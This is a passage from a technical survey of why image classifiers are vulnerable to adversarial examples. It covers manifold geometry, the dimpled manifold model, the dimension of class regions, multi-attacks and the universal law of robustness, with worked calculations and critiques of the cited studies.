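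Some learning methods are robust even when the codimension is high. When training examples are densely spaced on the surface, the region closest to each one stretches far out at right angles to the surface. A nearest-neighbour rule therefore extends the correct label in those directions, even though no training data lies there.

The best boundary also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this with two concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, as before, the best boundary in the ℓ2 norm is the sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from both classes.

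For the ℓ∞ norm, start at the inner sphere's north pole, where one coordinate is 1 and all the others are 0. Place a cube with sides of length 2Δ on the pole and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then at ℓ∞ distance Δ from both classes, so the best ℓ∞ boundary passes through it. Each upper corner has d − 1 coordinates of size Δ and one equal to 1 + 2Δ, so

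(d − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 1.3².

This gives Δ = 0.033 for d = 500 and 0.014 for d = 3,072, and Δ shrinks like 1/√d. The centre lies directly above the pole, so its ℓ2 distance from the pole is also Δ. In 3,072 dimensions, the best boundary against ℓ∞ attacks therefore comes about ten times closer to the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance than the best boundary against ℓ2 attacks. But the theorem describes the worst points on the sphere, and random points are almost never near a pole.

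Schott and colleagues reported that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, was only 35% accurate under ℓ2 attacks. They described this as overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network learned what it was trained to learn, because no single boundary is generally best in both norms. One of Schott and colleagues' own models had the opposite weakness, with 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 8% under ℓ∞ attacks.

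### What training leaves in the unused directions

The tube argument doesn't explain why a network's labels should change so close to the surface. Melamed and colleagues give a reason for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each hidden unit starts with random weights, and each training step changes them by a combination of training inputs. These inputs have no component outside the subspace, so the component of the weights outside it keeps its random starting value. This component doesn't affect the network's output on the training data, but it does affect the output once an attacker moves an input off the subspace.

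Suppose u of the d input directions are unused, and a of the m hidden units are active, meaning that they have a positive output. With high probability, the part of the network's gradient that lies in the unused directions has a length of at least

√(a·u/(2·m·d)).

If CIFAR-10 lay entirely in its first 216 principal components and half the units were active, the slope in an unused direction would be 0.48. If that slope stayed constant, a step of about 10 in that direction would be enough to cancel an output of 5. By comparison, an input whose coordinates are about 1 in size has a length of about 55.

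Because the slope may in fact change, a further theorem constructs a successful attack directly, with a length of at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/b) · √(d/u),

where N(x) is the network's output, whose sign decides the label, and b is the number of active units that push it towards the other label. The attack uses the same line for every input and adjusts only the length and sign. The bound doesn't grow with d if the fractions b/m and u/d stay fixed, whereas the length of a typical input grows like √d.

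For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees little. It requires u to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), which limits the network to eight hidden units when d is 3,072. Even if a quarter of those units are active and push towards the other label, the bound for an output of 1 is about 47, nearly the length of the input. Melamed and colleagues call the limit on hidden units a technical limitation of their proof.

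The explanation suggests reducing the vulnerability by starting with smaller random weights or by adding a penalty that shrinks all weights during training. If the penalty shrinks the unused weights by one part in 10,000 at each step, the gradient in the unused directions falls to at most 1/√d after about 44,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Attacks in the unused directions and unrestricted attacks then needed larger changes to succeed, while attacks within the 32 dimensions were almost unaffected.

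Haldar and colleagues object that this weakness disappears if training runs to convergence. The trained part of the weights keeps growing, so the random remainder becomes negligible in comparison. In their own model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random shift in all directions, including those the main signal doesn't use. At convergence, the weights are combinations of training inputs and therefore contain these shifts. In ordinary training, the shifts act like constants added to each unit's input, but an attacker can change them. Haldar and colleagues prove that the network still classifies typical inputs correctly, but that the attack needed to fool it shrinks as the number of unused directions grows, approaching zero for ℓ∞ attacks.

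Melamed and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to leftover random weights, while Haldar and colleagues attribute it to weights built from faint signals in the data. An earlier experiment helps distinguish these explanations. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) removed all the fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training images, which emptied three-quarters of the input directions. If leftover weights were the main problem, a network trained on these images should have been easy to attack in the emptied directions. Instead, it became much harder to attack there, and it still classified 89.7% of test images correctly. Continuing to train an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the filtered images had the same effect.

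For that network, the faint signals therefore seem to matter more than leftover weights. The experiment shows that a higher codimension can go together with larger margins in the unused directions. It does not refute the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, since the network was deep and convolutional and a penalty on its weights may have removed the leftover weights.

### The dimpled manifold model

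*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a more general account of how a boundary comes to lie close to the data. If red and blue clusters are arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet inside a cube, a boundary made of vertical walls has to wind around every cluster. It is easier to lay the boundary almost flat along the sheet, bending it slightly below the red clusters and slightly above the blue ones.

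Shamir and colleagues divide training into a fast "clinging" phase, in which the decision boundary moves close to the surface, and a slower "dimpling" phase, in which shallow dents put each training example on the correct side. The dents can be shallow because the network's scores change steeply at right angles to the surface, so an attacker needs only a small step in that direction. If the step changes a cat image's label to "guacamole", it looks like noise because it points away from the surface and not towards any real picture of guacamole.

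The model also explains a puzzling result by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered training images so that a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on only the altered images, labeled with those wrong classes. The new network still classified many unaltered images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to faint features that predict the label but people don't notice.

In the dimpled model, the original boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamoles. The altered cats, now labelled "guacamole", lie a little below it, and the altered guacamoles, now labelled "cat", lie a little above it. A boundary that separates the altered images can therefore be almost the same as the original. The two explanations are compatible, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge, since the faint features may be what the network detects in directions off the surface.

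Shamir and colleagues observed both phases when they trained a small network on a flat sheet in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50. That distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, which fits their model. But it was already small before training, and a short distance does not show that the boundary runs parallel to the surface.

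### Do attacks avoid the surface?

If the boundary runs along the surface, the shortest attack should point away from the surface. To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Small changes to those numbers give the directions along the surface. The researchers measured how much of each ℓ2 attack lay along these directions, and how much longer the attack had to be when restricted to them.

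Both measurements must be compared with chance, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a surface with few dimensions. The table gives the expected values for a random direction and for attacks confined to a random subspace. The values for attacks come from the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues in the section on random noise.

| Dataset | Dimension of the fitted surface | Share of the attack's squared length along the surface | Expected for a random direction | Increase in length when confined to the surface | Expected for a random subspace |
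|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.6× | 7.0× |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 128 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.2× | 4.9× |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 3,584 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.7× | 6.5× |

The attacks point mostly off the surface, but about as much as random directions would. They point off it more than expected by chance only on CIFAR-10, and clearly less than expected by chance on MNIST. Attacks confined to directions off the surface were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, and we would expect 1% to 2% by chance. These figures therefore don't show that the networks are especially sensitive off the surface, because we would also expect them if the networks were about equally sensitive in every direction and most directions were off the surface.

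The fitted surfaces were also crude. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were an average ℓ2 distance of 7.9 from the originals, while an attack needed a change of only about 0.3. Shamir and colleagues also report a mean squared error that implies a smaller distance of about 0.55, but even that is larger than the change an attack needed.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) avoided this problem by building a dataset with an exactly known surface. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. After an ordinary attack, the closest point on the surface was almost always the original picture, so the attack had left the surface almost at a right angle. Again, a random change would give nearly the same result. With the font and letter fixed, the transformations have only six degrees of freedom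 in a 784-dimensional space, so over 99% of the length of a random change also lies off the surface.

### Margins in different directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margin, the length of the shortest successful attack, within chosen sets of directions. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction determines the label and the other 99 contain only noise. In a network with ten hidden layers, the median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 within the other 99. In random three-dimensional subspaces that exclude the informative direction, it was 102.

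This network learned to ignore most of what was irrelevant, which seems to conflict with boundary tilting. But training pushes a network to ignore a noisy direction, because relying on that direction would cause errors in training. If the data don't vary at all in a direction, training on accuracy alone has no such effect.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues grouped directions in image space by spatial frequency, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images, the pattern of margins largely reversed, so it came mainly from the data rather than the networks' design. On CIFAR-10, margins were similar at all frequencies.

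The ImageNet networks were most fragile at low frequencies, where natural images vary most, and a flat approximation of the data would include those directions. This counts against the simplest version of the account, in which the data lie in a flat subspace and attacks exploit the directions outside it. A curved surface could still fit the measurements, because at any one image it follows only some of the low-frequency directions, and an attacker can use the others.

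### Attacks that stay on the surface

Another realistic picture could still fool a classifier that was perfectly robust off the surface. To find such pictures, Stutz and colleagues used generators that turn a short list of numbers into an image of a given class, and let the attacker change only those numbers. On handwritten letters and digits, people could make sense of the changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. These attacks were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

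More training data also affected the two kinds of attack differently. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the error rate on new images fell, attacks along the surface succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. They conclude that adversarial examples on the surface are ordinary errors that an attacker has looked for. The link between the error rate and the success of attacks along the surface was weaker for pictures of clothing, where the generators were less accurate.

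Fawzi and colleagues' theorem about smooth generators also concerns attacks of this kind. Several groups have tried replacing each input with the nearest realistic picture as a defence, but this cannot remove such attacks.

The concentration argument can also apply on the surface, but it then depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension. If the surface were a sphere in 28 dimensions and a classifier erred on 1% of it, the formula of Gilmer and colleagues would allow an average distance of up to about 0.44 to the nearest error, compared with 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Concentration in so few dimensions would allow errors to be much farther from typical images than ordinary attacks need to move them.

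After adversarial training, the attacks that still succeed may stay closer to the surface. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposes that the training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. Shamir and colleagues argue that it deepens the dimples, so that leaving the surface saves less distance. Under either explanation, attacks on robust networks should look more like real changes of class. This is consistent with the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which people also misread some of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

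## How much of the input space does a network assign to each class?

Photographs of cats vary in relatively few directions, but a network also classifies inputs that look nothing like a cat as "cat". Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that these extra inputs explain adversarial examples. They say the inputs that a network confidently classifies as "cat" spread through the input space in almost every direction, so some of them lie close to any picture.

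### Sampling the inputs a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of points in the unit cube where the network gives that class a probability above 90%. "Class region" is a plainer term, since the set need not be a thin surface, as "manifold" might suggest.

To find a member of the region, they start from a picture with uniformly random pixel values. They take a gradient step to increase the class's log probability, then clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1. They repeat both steps until the probability passes 90%, then start again from a new random picture, up to a million times.

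Their main estimate of the region's dimension uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_D of the samples along their D principal components, where D is the input dimension:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. Unequal variances lower it. With a variance of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in each of a hundred others, the ratio is about 4, although the samples vary in 101 directions.

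The second estimate comes from dividing each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest neighbour. For points spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds any given μ ≥ 1 with probability μ^(−d), so the observed ratios give an estimate of d. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat high estimates as lower bounds.

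| Network | Input dimension | Participation ratio, network's class region | Participation ratio, natural images | Nearest-neighbour estimate, network's class region | Nearest-neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
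| CLIP, 224 × 224 pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, so Salvatore and colleagues replaced the 90% threshold with a similarity score of 0.6. This is about twice the score that real photographs reach with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat". At the higher resolution, a caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

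Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign a class to exponentially many inputs that people would not put in that class. They call this "exponential misalignment".

### Why a region with more dimensions should be closer

A simple model connects dimension with distance. Suppose the class region is a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at c, and that c and x are random points in the D-dimensional unit cube. The squared distance between them then averages D/6, or 1/6 per dimension of the cube.

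1. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, moving around inside it brings us no closer to x. These directions contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance.
2. In the ellipsoid's own d directions, x is about √(d/6) from the centre. If we treat the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R, only the excess over R counts. Salvatore and colleagues set R to the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

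Adding the two parts gives

squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

They draw the radii uniformly between 6 and 30, which gives the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume they estimate for a standard network's class region. R is then 19.3, and the second term is zero until d reaches about 2,230. Up to that point, the squared distance falls by 1/6 with each added dimension, from 510 at d = 10 to 470 at d = 250.

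In their simulation, the squared distance is about 50 when d = 3,072, but the formula gives 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball and ignores its short axes. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with the same radii also gives a squared distance of about 50.

### Eighteen networks

The account predicts that more robust networks have class regions that are lower-dimensional and farther from a random point. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio fell to about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension to about 150. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample rose from almost zero to about 600. They found the same trends in ImageNet networks.

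The samples themselves also changed, as four of the networks show.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of some class regions | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | about 3,060 on average | Noise |
| Wong and colleagues (2020) | 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| Wu and colleagues (2020) | 60% | about 300 (dog and horse) | Recognisable dog and horse |
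| Peng and colleagues (2023) | 71% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognisable deer, dog and horse |

Even the most robust networks produce samples that are far from natural images by this measure. The directions in which the samples vary most align with those of photographs barely better than chance.

The network of Wong and colleagues fits the account less well, because its frog region has almost the same participation ratio as a standard network's regions even though it resists attacks on 43% of images. A large gain in robustness therefore doesn't require every class region to lose many dimensions.

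### Do the samples inherit their dimension from the noise?

Every sample used for the dimension estimates starts as noise, which itself varies in all 3,072 directions. Salvatore and colleagues do not report what their formula gives for the noise alone. The objection that follows does not come from a published critique.

For N samples of uniform noise, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, which almost exactly match the values for the two standard networks. A rough calculation of the nearest-neighbour estimate for noise gives around 500 and 3,500, also close to the values in the table. A standard network becomes confident after such a short step that the samples are still essentially the initial noise.

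As a partial control, described in the appendices, Salvatore and colleagues also started from natural images, but only for the class "truck", and they report only the distances. These correlated strongly with the distances from noise and were slightly shorter. A tiny change to a photograph of something else is therefore enough to make a standard network confidently classify it as a truck. A million photographs altered this way would still vary almost exactly as unaltered photographs do, so their participation ratio should be near 10. The same region would then appear to have about 10 dimensions or 3,060, depending on whether the search started from photographs or from noise.

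The short distances still show that a standard network's class regions extend in nearly every direction, as Salvatore and colleagues claim, and they are better evidence for this than the participation ratio is. The average squared distance from random points in the cube to a k-dimensional flat set is at least (D − k)/12. If the average squared distance to a class region is below 1, the region can't fit in any flat subspace with fewer than 3,060 dimensions.

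The same inequality implies that samples ending up in a flat 250-dimensional subspace must have moved an average squared distance of at least 235 from the noise. Their two predictions therefore overlap. Since low dimension already implies a long distance, finding them together is weak evidence that one causes the other.

### Dimension, volume and robustness

A high dimension also doesn't imply a large volume. A cube with sides of 0.5 has a participation ratio of 3,072 but fills only one part in 10^925 of the unit cube. A network can assign a probability above 90% to only one label for a given input, so the ten class regions of CIFAR-10 can't overlap. They therefore fill at most a tenth of the cube each on average, even though each region can come close to nearly every point in it.

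These distances are also much larger than those in robustness tests. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a length of at most 1.74, or about 3 when squared, while the squared distances to the class regions of robust networks are in the hundreds. An attack succeeds if it changes the label of a photograph, but the sampling starts from noise and must reach a chosen class with 90% confidence. The control on trucks suggests that the two distances rise together, but we can't infer from a network's distance from noise whether it withstands an attack of length 1.74.

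The evidence that dimension affects robustness is correlational. No experiment in the study directly lowered the dimension of a network's class regions and then measured its robustness. Most of the robust networks were trained adversarially, and that training alone could push other classes away and make it harder to turn noise into an image the network confidently classifies as "cat". In that case, the lower dimension would be a consequence of robustness.

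### Cutting the space with random slices

An earlier study that Fort and Ganguli also co-authored, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), measured the dimension of class regions differently and found the opposite trend for another kind of robustness. The study searched for a chosen class within random flat slices of the input space. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if slices with d* dimensions are just large enough to reach the class with 50% confidence, the class region has an effective dimension of about D − d*.

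For a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class's region had an estimated dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072, so slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach it. Among ordinary networks of different widths, those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to corruptions such as blur. More training data also raised the dimension, while random labels lowered it. Averaging several networks was the only method tested that improved performance and lowered the dimension.

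These results don't contradict the correlation found in 2026, because resistance to noise differs from resistance to attack and the two methods measure different things. A slice extends without limit, so a half-space would score 3,071 even if it were far from every image. But the 2022 results show that lower-dimensional regions don't always make a better classifier.

The two papers also disagree about the participation ratio of the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. Fort and colleagues give about 260, the level of today's most robust networks, while Salvatore and colleagues give about 10. The lower figure is more plausible, because Fort and colleagues' 2022 paper also reports that about 98 principal components hold 90% of a class's variance. Under the formula above, this limits the ratio to about 98/0.9², or 121.

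### Changing only a few pixels

Slices can also be aligned with the pixel axes. If an attacker may change only 11 pixels, but by any amount, the reachable pictures form an 11-dimensional slice. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that changing about m coordinates is enough to reach any of m classes, however many coordinates the input has.

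A ReLU network is linear within each of its pieces, so adjusting m input coordinates is usually enough to move its m class scores in any direction. An attacker picks an image of the target class and changes the original image step by step until its scores match those of the target image. Each step may enter a new linear piece, but the attacker keeps adjusting roughly the same m coordinates, so the number of changed coordinates doesn't grow. On MNIST, which has ten classes, changing a single set of 11 pixels could make the network classify a digit as any other digit with high confidence.

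Simpler classifiers can need even fewer changes. Twenty flat boundaries can divide the input space into about a million cells. Shamir and colleagues estimate that if inputs have more than about 250 coordinates, changing two is typically enough to move from any cell to any other. In their experiment, they reached about 35% of the cells with 250 coordinates, and the share rose quickly as they added more.

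The argument allows coordinates to take any value, including values far outside the range of a real pixel. It also works only when the attacker's budget limits the number of coordinates changed, because many small steps in the same few coordinates can add up to a very large ℓ2 distance. It therefore shows that an attacker can reach every class from every picture within a thin slice, but not that those classes are nearby.

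### How many directions lead to an error?

Far fewer directions are useful to an attacker with a limited ℓ2 budget. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular changes could each fool a network on the same picture.

If the boundary is flat and the budget is k times the margin, a full-length step crosses the boundary when its component directly toward the boundary is at least 1/k of the step's length. Across a set of mutually perpendicular steps of this length, the squares of the fractions directed toward the boundary add up to at most 1, so at most k² of the steps can cross it. An attacker can construct that many if the input has enough dimensions.

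Tramèr and colleagues used this construction on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5. For fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 directions per digit that fooled the network, of which 25 also fooled a second network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For convolutional networks, they found an average of 15 directions that fooled the first network, of which 2 also fooled the second.

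These counts are compatible with class regions that have nearly 3,072 dimensions. The far side of a flat boundary is a full-dimensional half-space, but at most 25 mutually perpendicular directions can reach it with a budget of five times the margin. Doubling the budget quadruples this number, so the count depends on the budget as well as the network.

Attacks on different images also share directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found that decision boundaries near CIFAR-10 images are almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and that many images share the curved directions. In two networks, 200 of these shared directions contained 60% to 64% of the length of a typical adversarial perturbation, compared with 25% for random noise. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 attacks on each of three CIFAR-10 images and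 found some evidence that the attacks made with robustly trained networks lie near a low-dimensional subspace.

### One change for a hundred pictures

A single perturbation can also give many pictures different chosen labels at once. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, used gradients to find one perturbation that moved every picture in a batch toward its own randomly chosen label. With an ImageNet network at 224 by 224 pixels, this succeeded on every picture in batches of up to about 160. The perturbations were considerably larger than the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Pictures of random noise were as easy to attack as photographs.

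Fort uses this to estimate how many separate cells of confident predictions surround a picture. If a perturbation gives each of n pictures one of C labels at random, the chance that they all get the chosen labels is 1 in C^n, so there must be about C^n cells for some perturbation to succeed. With 1,000 labels and 100 pictures, that is 10^300 cells. Fort argues that no defence could train on examples from all of them.

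This estimate assumes that an attacker can only try cells at random, but a gradient attack doesn't search at random. Suppose there are two labels and n pictures, each at distance r from its own flat boundary. If the directions to these boundaries are perpendicular to each other, adding up the individual attacks gives one perturbation of length r√n that changes every label. For 100 pictures, it is ten times as long as an attack on one picture. This multi-attack succeeds even though each picture has only two regions around it, so successful multi-attacks don't prove that there are exponentially many cells.

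Another of Fort's experiments is better evidence that the space is finely divided. He chose five different labels and found a single perturbation that produced them in order when he added it to a picture of an aeroplane once, twice and so on up to five times. A straight line through input space from the picture therefore crosses at least five other class regions in an order he chose.

Fort also found that networks trained on random labels were easier to redirect in this way and that averaging several networks made them harder to redirect. Random labels and averaging both lowered the dimension of class regions in the 2022 study, so dimension alone does not predict how easily these attacks succeed.

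### Are the regions connected?

A line that passes through many regions may pass through the same one several times. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether the points with a given label form one connected region or many separate ones. They drew a straight line between two points with the same label. If the midpoint had a different label, they moved it the shortest distance that gave it the same label as the endpoints. They repeated this on each half until the whole path seemed to stay in the region.

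They tried this on an ImageNet network with 1,000 pairs of photographs, 1,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example, and 1,000 pairs of a photograph and altered noise. They found a path every time, and it was usually almost straight. An adversarial example classified as a puma thus appears to belong to the same region as photographs of real pumas, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets. However, the regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label had that label too about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

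*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a 2023 survey, describes a theorem that certain networks can have disconnected regions only if at least one layer is wider than the input. The first layer of a ResNet-50 is wider than its input, so the theorem doesn't rule out disconnected regions in such networks.

A connected region can still have holes, like a ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, drew closed loops, each through four images with the same predicted label, and tried to fill each loop with a surface that kept that label. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet networks. As a check, they built an artificial region with a known hole, and their method correctly failed to fill loops around the hole when it was large enough.

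The method checks labels only at separate points on the surface. It accepts a patch without checking its interior once the patch's corners are within about half a brightness step per pixel of each other. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.76. Attacks on ordinary networks often succeed with smaller changes than this. For example, Ford and colleagues found an error at a distance of 0.024 from the panda photograph. A filled loop could therefore contain small patches with other labels.

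## How many parameters does a smooth classifier need?

A network can be large enough to fit its training data but too small to fit them smoothly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves this for noisy data. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Fitting them smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant, takes about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension. If the same holds for photographs, there may be robust classifiers that many of today's networks are too small to represent.

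### The law of robustness

Suppose a function f predicts a label between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, so the same input can come with different labels. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label for a given input, and no predictor can have a mean squared error below σ² on new data. A function whose error on its training data is below σ² has fitted some of the noise.

Scale the inputs so that their typical length is 1, and suppose that f's training error is at least Δ below σ². With high probability over the choice of training examples, every such function in a class with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least

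L ≥ (Δ/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. With one parameter per training example, L is therefore at least about √d, or 55 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. Reducing L to about 1 takes nd parameters, which is 154 million for 50,000 such images.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the parameters must not be extremely large, and a small change to them must change the function only a little. Second, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. The data may also form separate clusters, each with such a distribution, as long as there are far fewer clusters than examples. Third, σ² must be positive, because without noise a smooth function with few parameters may fit all the data. For example, comparing an input's length with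 a single threshold separates the two concentric spheres from earlier, however many examples there are.

### Why fitting noise smoothly takes nd parameters

The proof is simplest when the labels are coin tosses between −1 and 1 and the function has to match all of them.

1. Take one function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone draws the data. Isoperimetry keeps f close to its average value at nearly every input. That average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. At a random input, f therefore equals +1 with a probability of at most 2e^(−d/(2cL²)).
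2. About half of the n examples have the label +1, and f has to be right on all of them. Ignoring constants in the exponent, the chance of this is at most e^(−nd/L²).
3. A class of N functions has N chances to fit the data. The probability that at least one succeeds is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, N·e^(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L².
4. A network with p real parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid barely changes the function and leaves a finite list. For that list, ln N is about p times a logarithmic factor, so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

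For 50,000 Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions, c is 1. A function with L = 10 then matches an unfavourable label with a probability of about 4 in 10 million, and all 25,000 such labels with a probability below one in 10^159,000. With 16-bit parameters, a network needs at least 33,000 parameters for its class to contain enough functions to offset so small a probability. For L = 2, it needs about 860,000.

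The constants in the general theorem are much worse. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) works them out but does not try to minimize them. For the same inputs and coin-toss labels, Peter's version guarantees an L above 1.41 only for networks with fewer than 100 parameters. But any function that fits opposite labels on two inputs 1.41 apart has an L of at least 1.41 anyway. The law therefore describes how the required number of parameters grows, and any estimate for a real dataset has to assume that the true constants are moderate.

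The growth rate cannot be improved much. Random points in high dimensions are far apart, so one can place a smooth bump on each training input, with a height equal to its label. The sum of the bumps fits every label with a constant L. Each bump is described by d coordinates and one label, so the sum takes n(d + 1) numbers. Projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions first saves parameters, but it shrinks the distances between the inputs by a factor of about √(nd/p) and makes the bumps steeper by the same factor.

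The law of robustness still applies when a large network is compressed into a small one. Bubeck and Sellke show that if only s of p parameters are non-zero, s replaces p in the bound, up to a factor logarithmic in p. A network whose training is stopped early can be exempt, because the law applies only to functions that have fitted some of the noise.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% when the network reached roughly 200,000 parameters, and rose to about 95% at three million.

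MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is 47 million, but the digits vary in far fewer than 784 directions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds with a smaller "effective dimension", and they prove this for some curved surfaces. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts between one and ten million parameters. The experiments suggest between 200,000 and three million, while the rule of one parameter per example would predict about 60,000.

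The comparison also applies the law loosely. MNIST digits have little label noise, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat as noise the few percent of digits that good ordinary models get wrong. The law concerns training error and ℓ2 distances, but the experiments measured accuracy on new digits under ℓ∞ attacks.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke take 14 million images with about 200,000 values each and assume the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude lower. Under their law, a smooth classifier would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had between 100 million and one billion at the time, so they suggest that robust models might not exist yet simply because networks are too small.

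This prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Ten to 100 billion parameters correspond to a dimension between about 700 and 7,000. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give only 560 million parameters, within the size range of networks that already existed. They point out that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because a small surface behaves as if it had more dimensions. A d-dimensional sphere of radius r counts as having d/r² dimensions, so a 40-dimensional sphere of radius 0.2 would count as 1,000-dimensional. Nobody has measured the equivalent of this radius for photographs, so the law gives no firm number for ImageNet.

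Later results on CIFAR-10 are similarly ambiguous. With an effective dimension of 28, nd is 1.4 million for the 50,000 training images. The networks of Bartoldson and colleagues all had more parameters than that, between 6 and 316 million, yet none exceeded 74% robust accuracy. But they were trained on up to 300 million artificial images, for which nd is 8.4 billion even in 28 dimensions. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on both the training and test images are clearer evidence that a standard design is large enough for those 60,000 images.

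### Changing the assumptions about the data

Without isoperimetry, the bound is weaker. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that L is at least about √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region. A constant L then requires about n parameters instead of nd. The factor d drops out of the exponent in step 1 because a high dimension no longer forces a smooth function to stay near its average.

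Wu, Huang and Zhang give another bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Among n inputs in a bounded d-dimensional region, some are within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and noise can give them different labels, so the Lipschitz constant L must be at least about n^(1/d). For 50,000 inputs, this minimum is about 224 in two dimensions, 1.5 in 28 dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072, so the bound matters only when the dimension is low.

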